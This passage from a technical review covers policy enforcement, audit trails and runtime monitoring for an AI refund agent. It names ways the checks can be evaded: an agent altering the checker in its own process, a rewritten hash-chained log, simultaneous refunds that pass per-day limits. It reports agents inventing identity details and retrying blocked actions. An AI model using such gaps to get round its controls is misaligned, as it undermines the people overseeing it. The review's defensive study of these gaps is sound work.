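**The agent cannot alter the checker.** Besanson ranks four places for a rule from weakest to strongest: the prompt, the orchestrator's code, the tool itself, and infrastructure outside the agent's process. Microsoft (2026) says the toolkit's checks can run "in the same process" as the agent. This is probably adequate for a refund agent that can only write text and call four fixed tools. But an agent that can run its own code in that process might change the policy or the variable that stores the decision.

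A checker is also less dependable if a language model supplies its facts. Besanson advises against model calls in runtime checks because they are slow and bring back the unpredictability the check is supposed to limit. Microsoft's format allows them. It guarantees the same decision for the same input, but that input includes the model's answer, so a different answer about the same refund can change the decision.

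A policy that works for sequential requests can also fail when an agent sends several at once. Suppose R2 limits the total refunded to each customer per day, and the agent simultaneously proposes two 300-dollar refunds that together exceed the limit. Each check counts no earlier refunds that day, so both payments go out. The system has to process such requests one at a time or reserve the amount of the first refund when it allows it.

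### Judging a program and judging its requests

Instead of checking each payment, the airline could try to check a program before it runs, such as a script the agent has written to process a batch of refunds. McCann argues that this can't work in general because of a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to properties of what a program does, not how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

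No checker can always determine whether a script would ever pay an unapproved refund. Suppose one could. For any program *P* that makes no payments, we could write a script that first runs *P* and then pays an unapproved refund. The script would break the rule exactly when *P* finishes, so the checker could determine whether any such program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

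The gate avoids the problem because it doesn't need to predict what the script will do. When the script requests a payment, the gate receives a tool name, an amount and an approval record, and any program can compare 620 with 500. Each payment has to pass the gate, however complicated the script is.

This is a good argument for checking requests, but McCann concludes more from the theorem than it supports. The theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program, so one that is right about most programs, or that rejects whatever it can't verify, is still possible. McCann accepts that restricting the programming language can make advance checks possible, and Xavier and colleagues' search of workflow graphs is an example. The theorem also doesn't explain why content filters miss harmful text, because a filter checks one finished text and not every possible run of a program.

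McCann says that developers can't add this separation between computing and acting to an existing system as an extra layer. The refund agent already largely has the separation, since its model can act only through tool calls. An agent with unrestricted access to a computer's command line would need more rebuilding.

### What the machine-checked proofs establish

In *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, McCann (2026) proves properties of such a boundary in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a proof. The development contains 454 theorems and models a system by Mashin, McCann's company. In the model, programs can't act on the outside world directly. They issue 14 types of request, such as a web request or a call to a language model. The boundary performs a request only if it passes four checks. If a check fails, the modelled program runs forever without doing anything.

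The main theorem states that every program run through this boundary satisfies a safety property, but that property requires only that a check, passed or failed, come before the first outside action. It tracks this with a flag that starts as "false", becomes "true" after the first check, and stays "true". A run with one failed check followed by two payments would therefore satisfy the property. Stronger protection comes from the boundary itself, which is built to check every request, and from a separate theorem that a denied request causes no outside action.

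These results apply to the model. They extend to a real airline only if Rocq and its libraries are correct, the running software behaves like the model, and nothing affects the world through a route the model omits, such as a compromised machine. The model also handles requests one at a time, so it doesn't cover the two simultaneous refunds of 300 dollars.

McCann used more than 70,000 random inputs to test whether the software matched the model. The 188th revealed a bug in the software, which refused a command that the specification allowed. After the repair, the tests found no disagreements. However, the paper is inconsistent about what the tests covered. The main text describes a comparison with the running system, but the limitations section says the tests used a reference version and not the running system directly.

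### An audit trail that others can check

The component that decides on a refund can also record the reasons. For each action, a SARC trace contains the state before and after, the constraints evaluated, their results and the response. It also names the people and agents on whose authority the action took place. Besanson's audit program compares this trace with the specification and tests whether:

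- the system evaluated every constraint that applied to the action
- it did so at an enforcement point suited to the constraint's class
- the response was the one declared in the specification
- the people and agents named had the authority for the action

A trace that contained a payment of 620 dollars but no evaluation of R2 would fail the first test. The program needs no access to the language model, and its work grows in proportion to the number of actions times the number of constraints. It found no discrepancies in the 50 simulated SARC runs, which is unsurprising because Besanson's own software had produced the traces in the required form. The program can't detect an action missing from the trace. To find a payment that bypassed the gate, the airline would have to compare the trace with its bank statements.

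Privacy can conflict with this kind of audit. By default, the logs described in Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* omit tool arguments and personal data. They would record that R2 escalated a refund but omit the amount, so an auditor could not repeat the decision unless the airline had stored the input elsewhere.

An auditor may also suspect that somebody has edited the log. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* specifies a hash chain, in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks its link to the next one. Somebody who controls the whole log could still recalculate every link undetected, unless an outsider holds a copy of the latest fingerprint.

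Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a signed receipt for each decision. Their framework, AgentBound, combines three judgments: whether the agent has permission for the action, whether its owner's signed rules allow it, and what the site that carries out the action says about its risks and whether anyone can reverse it. The strictest judgment wins. An agent may have permission to pay refunds up to a certain amount, for instance, while the owner's rules still require a manager's approval. The receipt records how the system reached its decision:

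1. The engine writes down the action, the three judgments, the outcome and the exact version of each set of rules.
2. The agent signs this record with its private key.
3. The AgentBound service signs the record, the agent's signature and the final decision together.
4. An auditor can later check both signatures, retrieve the same versions of the rules and run the decision again.

If somebody changed 620 dollars to 420 in a stored receipt, the signatures would no longer match. If the airline later raised R2's limit to 1,000 dollars, the auditor would still test the old refund against the old limit.

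A valid receipt shows what the service decided from the facts it received, but not that those facts were true. It also doesn't show that a payment followed, because the service issues the receipt before the payment tool runs. Kaul and colleagues assume that the signing keys stay secret and that every receipt reaches a log whose entries nobody can delete. If the airline runs both the agent and the service, it holds both keys and could sign a false receipt. An outside auditor would therefore learn more if another organisation ran the service or kept the log. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but have not yet published results.

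## Monitoring reliability in operation and responding when it falls

A release test shows only how the refund agent handled the test cases. After release, customers bring new problems, the airline changes its tools and the supplier may replace the model, so the airline has to keep checking R3. The policy engine's log can't show whether each customer got the right answer, so someone has to judge a random sample of finished cases. Reviewing 50 cases a day at six minutes each takes five hours of staff time. Relying on complaints would take less staff time but would miss most overpayments, because customers who receive too much money rarely complain.

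### A drift score from the logs

Judged cases accumulate slowly, so a faster signal from the logs is useful. Agent Behavioral Contracts, the framework that defines (*p*, δ, *k*)-satisfaction, includes a drift score. With the default weights that Bhardwaj and colleagues give, it is

*D* = 0.6 × *D*_compliance + 0.4 × *D*_distributional.

*D*_compliance is the weighted share of constraints that the agent is breaking. *D*_distributional is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's recent mix of actions and its mix in a reference period when it followed its contract. Both run from 0 (no drift) to 1.

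Take the refund agent's contract with its four constraints, R1, R2, S1 and S2, weighted equally. Suppose that in one week the agent never broke R1 or R2, but its latest reply lacked the case number (S1) at 8% of steps and was too long (S2) at 12%. The average lost compliance is (0 + 0 + 0.08 + 0.12)/4 = 0.05. The mix of tool calls also changed:

| Tool call | Reference, *p* | This week, *q* | Midpoint, *m* |
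|---|---|---|---|
| Look up booking | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Verify identity | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Pay refund | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Hand over to staff | 10% | 30% | 20% |

*D*_distributional = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*) ≈ ½ (0.062 + 0.053) ≈ 0.057

*D* ≈ 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.057 ≈ 0.053

This score is low even though the share of handovers tripled and the share of payments halved that week. The airline should compare it with the scores of its own ordinary weeks, not with the maximum of 1.

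The score can also miss serious problems, because the mix of actions does not show the order of the calls or the amounts paid. One breach of R1 in 1,000 steps would add only 0.00015 to the score, so hard constraints need their own alarm. A storm that cancels hundreds of flights could raise the score even though the agent is working well.

The framework also includes a model of how drift develops:

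d*D* = (α − γ*D*) d*t* + σ d*W*.

Here α is the rate at which behaviour drifts by itself, γ is the strength with which enforcement pulls it back, and the last term is random noise. Average drift settles at α/γ. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend making γ larger than α, which keeps the average below 1, but this is a very weak guarantee because the drift score can't exceed 1 anyway. They don't estimate α, γ or σ for any real agent in their experiments.

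### Checking the success rate every day

Suppose the airline wants to raise the agent's refund limit as soon as the judged cases show that it meets R3. Each morning, someone adds the new cases and recalculates an ordinary 95% confidence interval. This interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate if the airline checks only once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Checking every day raises the chance of an error, so if the airline acts on the first passing result, it may be acting on a lucky run of cases. With large, equal batches, the chance that at least one interval has missed the true rate is about 14% after five checks and 25% after 20, and it approaches 100% as the checks continue.

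Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a certificate that remains valid whenever the team stops. It works like a series of bets on the agent. The airline starts with an imaginary fortune of 1 and updates it after each judged case:

*E* = Π (1 + λ(*y* − *p*₀)), multiplying over all cases so far.

Here *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *p*₀ is the rate to beat (0.99 for R3), and λ sets the size of the bet. If the agent's chance of success never exceeds 99%, whatever happened in earlier cases, these bets can't make money on average. By a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance that the fortune ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The airline can check *E* as often as it likes and issue the certificate once *E* reaches 20.

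With λ = 0.5, each success multiplies the fortune by 1.005 and each failure multiplies it by 0.505. The agent needs 601 successes if it never fails, and about 137 more for each failure. If its true success rate is 99.5%, it needs about 1,900 cases on average, close to the 1,940 runs of the comparable fixed-size test. Being able to stop at any time therefore makes little difference to the number of cases needed in this example, although a badly chosen λ would increase it substantially.

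To check their software, Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated 8,000 streams of 500 cases for an agent whose success rate was exactly at the threshold, which was 80% in this test. They tried six bet sizes, and the highest rate of false certificates was 4.71%, within the 5% limit.

This certificate can't serve as an alarm because it stays in force once issued. In one test, the software issued it after 14 cases and kept it in force through 340 consecutive failures. That is correct, since Ville's theorem covers the whole history and not the agent's present condition, but a manager who saw "certified" on a dashboard could easily think the agent was still reliable.

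To detect a decline, the airline can instead bet on failures, against the claim that at most 1% of cases fail. With bets sized for a fall to 97% success, each failure triples the fortune and each success reduces it by about 2%. If the success rate fell to 97%, the fortune would typically reach 20 after roughly 250 judged cases, or five days of reviews.

The airline should restart the bet regularly, for example every month, because a long period of good results would shrink the fortune so far that a later decline would take much longer to show. Each restart has its own 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm, so with monthly restarts an agent exactly at 99% could cause one about once every 20 months.

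### Predicting a violation with ProbGuard

These methods detect a decline over many cases. A monitor can also estimate, during a single run, how likely a violation is later in that run. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and fetching a parcel from the porch are each harmless on their own. A rule that only detects the violation triggers once the ten minutes are up, too late to prevent it.

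ProbGuard works in four steps:

1. **Define abstract states.** An expert chooses a few true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". Each combination that can occur is a state.
2. **Learn a Markov chain.** The system records runs of the agent and counts how often each state follows each other state. These counts become probabilities, on the assumption that the next state depends only on the current one. The system can add 1 to the count of every possible transition, so that one it has never seen doesn't get a probability of zero.
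3. **Calculate the chance of staying safe.** A probabilistic model checker, a program that computes the probabilities of future events in such a chain, does this for each state.
4. **Intervene below a threshold.** During a run, the monitor identifies the current state and looks up its probability. If this is below the threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

For the refund agent, consider the danger of paying a customer twice after a payment call times out. In the "clear" state, no payment is in doubt. In "pending", a call has timed out and the agent doesn't know whether the money has left. "Double" means that the customer has received the money twice. Suppose the recorded runs give these probabilities for the next step:

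| From | To clear | To pending | To double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pending | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Double | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let *c*(*h*) and *u*(*h*) be the chances of avoiding a double payment for the next *h* steps, starting from "clear" and "pending". Both are 1 when *h* = 0. After that,

*c*(*h*) = 0.9 *c*(*h* − 1) + 0.1 *u*(*h* − 1)

*u*(*h*) = 0.5 *c*(*h* − 1) + 0.3 *u*(*h* − 1).

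| Steps ahead | Safe from "clear" | Safe from "pending" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.956 | 0.712 |

With a three-step horizon and a threshold of 0.9, the monitor raises an alert as soon as a payment is pending, and can prompt the agent to check the payment's status before trying again. With a threshold of 0.97, it would raise an alert in every state. Without a limit on the number of steps, the chain would need a safe final state such as "case closed", or the chance of staying safe would fall to zero.

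A fixed rule against making a second payment while the first is pending would be simpler and stricter here than prediction. Prediction is more useful when no single step is clearly wrong, as in the stove example.

### What ProbGuard achieved

The driving test used seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. The vehicle ran on Apollo, which combines neural networks with handwritten logic and contains no language model. With θ at 0.3, ProbGuard warned before all seven violations and raised no false alarms in a separate set of safe drives. The warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violations, but three came less than a second before, which is hardly enough time to brake.

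Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also report a warning 38.66 seconds ahead, but this was with θ at 0.7, where the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. With θ at 0.5, it raised an alarm in 75% of safe scenarios.

The household test used an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The monitor either stopped the agent or warned it and let it reconsider.

| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
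|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at 0.9 prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but it then finished only one task in ten. Warning the agent was a much better tradeoff, reducing unsafe runs by 27 percentage points and completed tasks by 12. But the agent could ignore a warning, and one run in seven was still unsafe. An airline with a refund agent might warn it about mistakes the airline can reverse and block the rest.

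Calculating a probability took about 430 milliseconds per decision in the household test. Because the chain doesn't change during operation, the system can calculate the probabilities in advance. Doing so reduced the delay to less than 50 milliseconds.

### When the chain no longer matches the agent

A fixed chain describes the agent as it was when the system recorded the runs. Suppose a new model retries pending payments more often, so that "pending" now leads to "double" half the time and to "clear" only a fifth of the time. The true chance of staying safe for three steps from "clear" falls from 0.956 to 0.89, below the threshold of 0.9, but the monitor still looks up 0.956 and raises no alert.

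The chain can also be wrong from the start. An agent may behave differently after its fifth timeout than after its first, but the chain uses the same "pending" state for both. More data would not fix this, because the abstract states don't include the number of timeouts. The expert would have to add a statement such as "more than one timeout so far".

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs. They calculated that keeping the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs in the driving test and 530 to about 100,000 in the household test. Even then, the guarantee holds only if the abstract states are adequate. The experiments therefore show that a rough chain can give useful warnings, but the airline shouldn't treat "0.71" as an accurate probability.

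*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) learns its model while the agent works. The model is a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of action from the uncertain outcome of that action. A logging layer records each change of state and updates the model's probabilities, and a model checker called Storm periodically recalculates the results. If a result crosses a limit, the software can alert a person or run a response that the developer has chosen.

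Koohestani's example is an agent that repairs software bugs. AgentGuard could estimate how many more cycles the agent needs, and a very high number would suggest that the agent is stuck in a loop. It could also calculate the maximum probability of a successful repair, which is the chance of success if the agent always chose the best action. A real agent may choose much worse actions, so its actual chance may be lower.

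Learning online reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it. If the software weights all past runs equally, 50 runs with a new model will hardly change probabilities based on 1,000 runs with the old one. The airline should start a new count when it changes the model, or give recent runs more weight. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani reports no measurements of whether it makes agents safer. Developers have to define the states by hand, and repeated checking takes a lot of computation as the state model grows.

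*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a wider review of how to validate agents, finds that most work on monitoring specifies local safeguards without connecting them to requirements, simulation and evidence for auditors.

### Responding to an alarm

Pan and colleagues recommend stronger responses to more severe risks, starting with extra logging, then pausing the agent, asking a person, blocking the action, and finally isolating the system. This order is sensible, but they give no figures for how much each response helps. The evidence for the individual responses varies a great deal.

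**Asking a person when confidence is low** works only if low confidence predicts mistakes. GPT-5.5's discrimination score on airline tasks is 0.72, so a confidence trigger would catch some of its mistakes but miss those it made with high confidence. Each referral also takes staff time, and a sudden increase in referrals could overload the approval queue.

The trigger can use outside detectors as well as the agent's own confidence. Two fraud detectors may miss the same claims, so the airline can't multiply their error rates to find the chance that both miss a claim. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for calculating an upper bound on the probability of a policy violation that holds however the detectors' errors are related. On standard benchmarks, the method balanced security and useful work better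 than earlier ones. If the airline knows each detector's error rate, it could refer a case whenever the bound exceeds a limit.

**Withdrawing permissions** works more dependably, because the gateway enforces it. Progent's low attack success rate supports tight permissions in general, though Shi and colleagues did not test reducing them after an alarm. The extra work for staff is easy to underestimate. With 100,000 refund conversations a year, handing every case to staff would mean about 270 cases a day, which is 27 hours of daily work at six minutes each. A smaller step is to lower the limit for automatic refunds or let the agent prepare payments for staff to approve.

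**Capping spending or steps** limits the damage from an agent that keeps trying. The hard part is to set a cap that really holds when a later failure sends work back to an earlier stage. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, show that if each stage has its own repair budget, two stages can go on repairing each other forever. They prove that the process ends if the whole system shares one budget of *R* repairs. The maximum number of attempts is then

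(*R* + 1) × (the sum of the attempts allowed at each stage).

Three stages with three attempts each allow at most 9 attempts without repairs, and at most 27 with a shared budget of two repairs. The airline can calculate this maximum before the run starts. The design also reserves part of the money so that an agent that reaches its limit can still write a handover for staff.

The researchers found six limits in their own work that were declared but not enforced, so the airline should test each cap by trying to exceed it. *Agent Contracts* (2026), another framework for limits on resources and time, notes that stopping a model call midway would need support from the model's provider. A cap therefore has to leave room for the call in progress. A cap also stops some legitimate long cases, and it doesn't measure whether the agent spent the money well.

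**Rolling back** can mean restoring an earlier version of the agent or reversing what it did. Restoring a version is quick if the airline has kept the old prompt, tools and rules and the supplier still offers the old model. Pan and colleagues cite studies of operational data suggesting that fixed rules combined with a monitor that checks whole runs can support rapid rollback. It is still difficult to tell from the traces what type of fault occurred and where, so the airline may have to roll back before it knows the cause. Restoring the old version won't fix a fault in the payment system or recover money already sent to the wrong person.

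**Retesting after a change** is well supported, because an upgrade can improve accuracy but make confidence a worse guide to mistakes, as the upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro did. An airline that kept its old confidence threshold after that upgrade would have referred the wrong cases. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that a model upgrade also invalidates their reliability certificate, so the betting has to restart from 1. For R3, that means at least several hundred judged cases and perhaps 2,000. Until those cases have been judged, the airline can keep the agent on a lower refund limit or run the new version on a small share of conversations.

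Judging whether a repair worked also requires statistics. Pan and colleagues analysed how often self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall slightly between late 2017 and late 2019. But the monthly counts varied more than they would if the events were independent, and after allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the trend from no change. Refund errors probably cluster in the same way, for instance during a payment outage. The airline should therefore count errors per conversation, not per week, and should not conclude that a new prompt worked because one month had few errors.

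## Testing whether enforced rules make an agent more reliable

Blocking forbidden payments can move the refund agent closer to R3 or further from it. To find out which, the airline needs a measure that covers both the result and whether the agent followed the rules.

The safe success rate (SSR) is the share of tasks completed correctly with no rule broken on the way. For *n* tasks, let *r*(*i*) be 1 if task *i* ends with the correct result and *v*(*i*) be 1 if the agent breaks at least one rule during it. Then

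SSR = (1/*n*) × Σ *r*(*i*)(1 − *v*(*i*)), summing over all tasks *i*.

Suppose the agent works on 100 refund tasks and proposes 200 forbidden actions across 90 of them, often trying again after a block. The checks stop 188 of these actions (94%). The other 12 go through, each in a different task.

| | Tasks | Correct result | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forbidden proposal | 10 | 8 | 8 |
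| Every forbidden proposal blocked | 78 | 5 | 5 |
| One forbidden action carried out | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 22 | 13 |

The system blocks 94% of the forbidden actions the agent proposes, but the agent completes only 13% of its tasks safely. Because the block rate is measured per proposal rather than per task, it would have risen to 97% (376 of 388) if the agent had made each blocked proposal twice, even though the agent would have helped no more customers.

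### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured this gap on τ-bench, with 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. They used two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, with about 20 and 9 billion parameters, and compared three designs:

- **Tool-Calling:** the model acts directly, with the policy in its prompt.
- **Triad:** the same model plans each step, proposes an action and then checks the proposal as a "verifier", using general guidelines.
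- **Triad-Safety:** the verifier's prompt also contains the policy rules.

When the verifier rejected a proposal, the model could revise it. After three rejections in a row, the system accepted the last proposal anyway. A separate script searched the traces for missing identity checks, missing customer consent and invented identifiers. Each design ran three times on every task, for 2,970 conversations in total.

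The verifier intercepted up to 94.1% of non-compliant proposals (GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks). But the safe success rate was below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, design and field.

| | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, Triad-Safety | Safe success, Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
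| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The safe success rate was already close to zero without the verifier, so the verifier did not cause the problem, but it did not fix it either.

The main cause was agents supplying invented identity details, which GPT-OSS-20B did in 93.7% of its retail conversations. The verifier was unlikely to stop this because its printed instructions required it to approve every tool that searches for a customer, and invented details could enter through those tools. This probably explains why almost every successful task still contained a violation despite the verifier's high interception rate. Sah and colleagues propose having a program reject any identifier that doesn't appear in earlier tool results instead.

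Agents also recovered poorly from blocks, but this matters less because both models were weak at the tasks to begin with. They succeeded in 18.7% of conversations with a rejection and no tool error, compared with 21.3% of conversations with neither. Accepting an agent's fourth choice after three rejections mattered even less, since only 28 conversations reached that limit.

The "tax" in the title is the extra work. With a planner and a verifier, the system made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. For GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, the average rose from 11.6 to 25.0 calls under Triad-Safety. Rejected proposals didn't use up turns with the customer, so this was mostly extra work within each turn. Much of it came from planning and checking every step, whether or not anything was wrong. A policy engine that compares an amount with 500 needs no model calls,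 so it would avoid most of this extra work.

### Tests on stronger models

Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of these figures. Two other 2026 studies of a similar question used more capable agents, and both had much better results.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly et al., 2026) tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on τ²-bench. Its guard checks each tool call against rules written in Lean, and has a machine-checked proof that its decisions follow the rules' formal meaning. A language model judged whether the agent had broken the benchmark's written policy. The last column below is a lower bound, assuming every conversation the judge flagged would otherwise have counted as a success.

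| | Success | Flagged by the judge | Safe success, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 72.7% | 9.7% | 63.0% |
| Guard, denial without a reason | 68.9% | 5.6% | 63.3% |
| Guard, denial with a reason | 70.9% | 6.5% | 64.4% |

If the judge was roughly right, well over half the tasks ended safely in every setup, so enforcing rules does not always lead to a safe success rate below 5%. But the bounds are too close together to show that the guard raised the rate. The judge was also the largest of the five models, so it graded some of its own conversations. Each task ran only once per setup.

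Without the guard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the Lean rules forbid, and with it they carried out none, as the design guarantees.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found a clearer benefit. They added four small checks, called gates, to the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. One gate looks up the booking and blocks a cancellation that the fare rules don't allow. The benchmark's cancellation tool carries out such a request without an error, so the agent gets no sign that the cancellation broke the rules.

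With the gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second set of runs with new random seeds gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

Most of the improvement came on tasks where a gate blocked a call. GPT-4o-mini's success rate on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. Nearly all of the benefit came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 calls and was right each time. Another gate was right in only 5% of its blocks. The gates helped little on retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden changes.

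Unlike safe success rates, these success rates could include tasks in which the agent broke a rule but left the database correct. The researchers also chose the four gates using the same benchmark. Runs with new seeds show that the improvement on those 50 tasks wasn't luck, but not how well the gates would work on other tasks.

### What the agent learns from a block

A denial with no explanation leaves the agent to guess what it did wrong. In the LeanGuard tests, agents recovered 48 denied actions when the denial included the violated rule and a hint, compared with 34 under bare denials. The added information also raised task success for four of the five models. Task success for the largest model fell from 75.9% to 71.2%, though with one run per task this drop could be chance.

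Better feedback can also reduce dangerous retries. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied cases where no retry was safe, blocking four small models' actions after the data those actions relied on had changed.

| What the agent learned after the block | Tried again anyway |
|---|---|
| The record has changed, with a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% |
| The record has changed, with its current state | 26.6% |
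| A required condition failed, with the current state | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, with the value found | 1.6% |

For R1, the message "denied: no successful identity check for the owner of booking B71" should therefore work better than "denied" alone. The engine still has to block any retry, because the message only affects how often the agent retries.

A system can go further and supply a compliant alternative. Agent-C, which makes the model replace a forbidden call with a different one, raised the safe success rate of all three models in its airline test, though only slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sankar and colleagues used Lean to search for a corrected call and prove that the rules allow it. The search repaired 88 of 252 recorded denials caused by a wrong argument, in a median of 2 milliseconds. They did not test these repairs in live conversations, and a repair that satisfies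 the rules may still not be what the customer wants. For example, lowering a 620-dollar refund to 500 dollars would satisfy R2 but underpay the customer.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) compares guarding single actions with guiding the agent through the whole procedure. Both methods used GPT-5.4 as the agent and the checker, with four runs per task. The agent completed 62.0% of airline tasks in all four runs with guidance and 58.0% with a guard. The corresponding figures were about 61% and 60% for retail tasks, and 61.4% and 20.2% for telecom tasks. Guidance seems to help most with long procedures, and less with fairly short ones such as a refund conversation.

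### When the scorers disagree

All these results depend on how the researchers decided whether a task had succeeded. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) scored the same 2,160 τ²-bench conversations in several ways. The benchmark's built-in scoring compares the final database and required actions with an answer key. A language-model judge reads the transcript. A third method, the commit-boundary check, compares only whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one.

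The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored a conversation twice, but its verdicts matched the built-in scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. It was far too lenient, passing 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the built-in scoring failed.

Im and a colleague then labelled 120 conversations by hand. In 11 of them, the agent made a change that the policy didn't allow, such as cancelling a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. The original judge passed all 11, with or without the policy document. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of them without the policy. When given the policy, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the human reviewers considered fully correct.

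The commit-boundary check also caught all 11, but this is true by definition, because the label applied only when the agent made a change in a task that called for none. The check caught 24 of the 53 conversations with a wrong decision about whether or how to change the data. For example, it would catch a refund to someone who was owed nothing, but not a $300 refund to someone who was owed $180.

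Even people found policy compliance hard to judge. The two reviewers agreed on it in 65% of cases at first, and in 74% after they met to clarify the criteria. An airline will have the same difficulty with rules like "be fair to the customer", but not with R1 and R2.

Im also tested whether gates reduced forbidden changes. Without gates, agents made such changes in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail conversations. The full set of gates checked each change, prompted the agent to correct any that failed, and ended the conversation if it couldn't. None of the eight comparisons showed a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple testing. In the retail tests with GPT-4.1, the results tended to get worse.

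The traces suggest this happened because GPT-4.1 mini, which checked each change for the gates, received a shortened record of the conversation. The software kept only the first 800 characters of each message, but 59.4% of retail tool results were longer. In one case, the gate rejected a valid change five times because the order's status appeared at character 950. In another, the record omitted the customer's identity check, and the gate repeatedly reported that nobody had verified the customer.

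Im reported the result without repairing the gates and rerunning the test. The result is therefore weak evidence against rules that ordinary code checks using complete facts, but it is a good example of how missing evidence can turn a safeguard into an obstacle.

### False alarms and over-blocking

A rule can catch many attacks and still be unusable because it stops too much ordinary work. Kekatos and colleagues replayed general rules on recorded runs. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8% of attack chains in STAC, a benchmark in which each step looks harmless by itself. They also raised false alarms in 29.3% of harmless runs, and that rate rose to 79.2% in AgentDojo's banking tasks.

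Suppose the airline's rules flagged attacks and harmless conversations at the overall AgentDojo rates, and 100 of its 100,000 annual refund conversations were attacks. The rules would flag about 70 attacks and 29,270 harmless conversations, so only about one alarm in 420 would be genuine. Reviewing the alarms at six minutes each would take more than 2,900 hours a year.

More specific rules can reduce false alarms. When the researchers flagged only transfers to unfamiliar payees instead of all transfers, false alarms in banking fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection fell from 79% to 70%. The false-alarm figures come from only 25 runs, but the same change also reduced false alarms in a much larger set of runs by other models.

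Replay doesn't show how much work the agent would have lost. The agent might have recovered after a false alarm and finished the task. It might also have made further mistakes that aren't in the recording.

Outdated information creates another kind of false alarm. Suppose the refund agent reads a booking, and somebody edits the record before the payment goes out. The edit might withdraw the approval, or it might just add a meal preference. Zheng and colleagues built such pairs of harmful and harmless changes for 16 operations on computer infrastructure and compared three guards:

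| The guard blocks if ... | Harmless changes blocked | All actions completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| the record has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| a fact that matters for safety no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

All three guards stopped every unsafe write in the conditions the rules covered. But the third guard depends on a complete list of relevant facts. It missed all five hazards that the researchers had left out of its rules, such as an approval that expired after the agent read it. The second guard caught three of the five because those three changed the record. For the airline, checking the relevant facts makes sense for ordinary refunds, and a stricter check of the whole record might be worth the delay for very large ones.

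Unsafe writes went through in 4.9% of decisions when the model supplied the record's version number, but in none when the software used the number it had saved from the original read.

Permissions can block harmless tasks even if every check works correctly. In DTap, a separate benchmark of attacks, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The researchers had given the agents permission only to read data, which prevented them from completing tasks that required changing it. In telecom, where the harmless tasks required no changes, completion stayed the same.

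### How a systematic review graded the evidence

Dantas and colleagues graded nine main claims from their 38 studies with GRADE, a method from medicine for rating how certain a body of evidence is. Each claim starts at "high" and drops one level for each of four problems:

- **Study limitations**, such as no released code or no measure of variation between runs.
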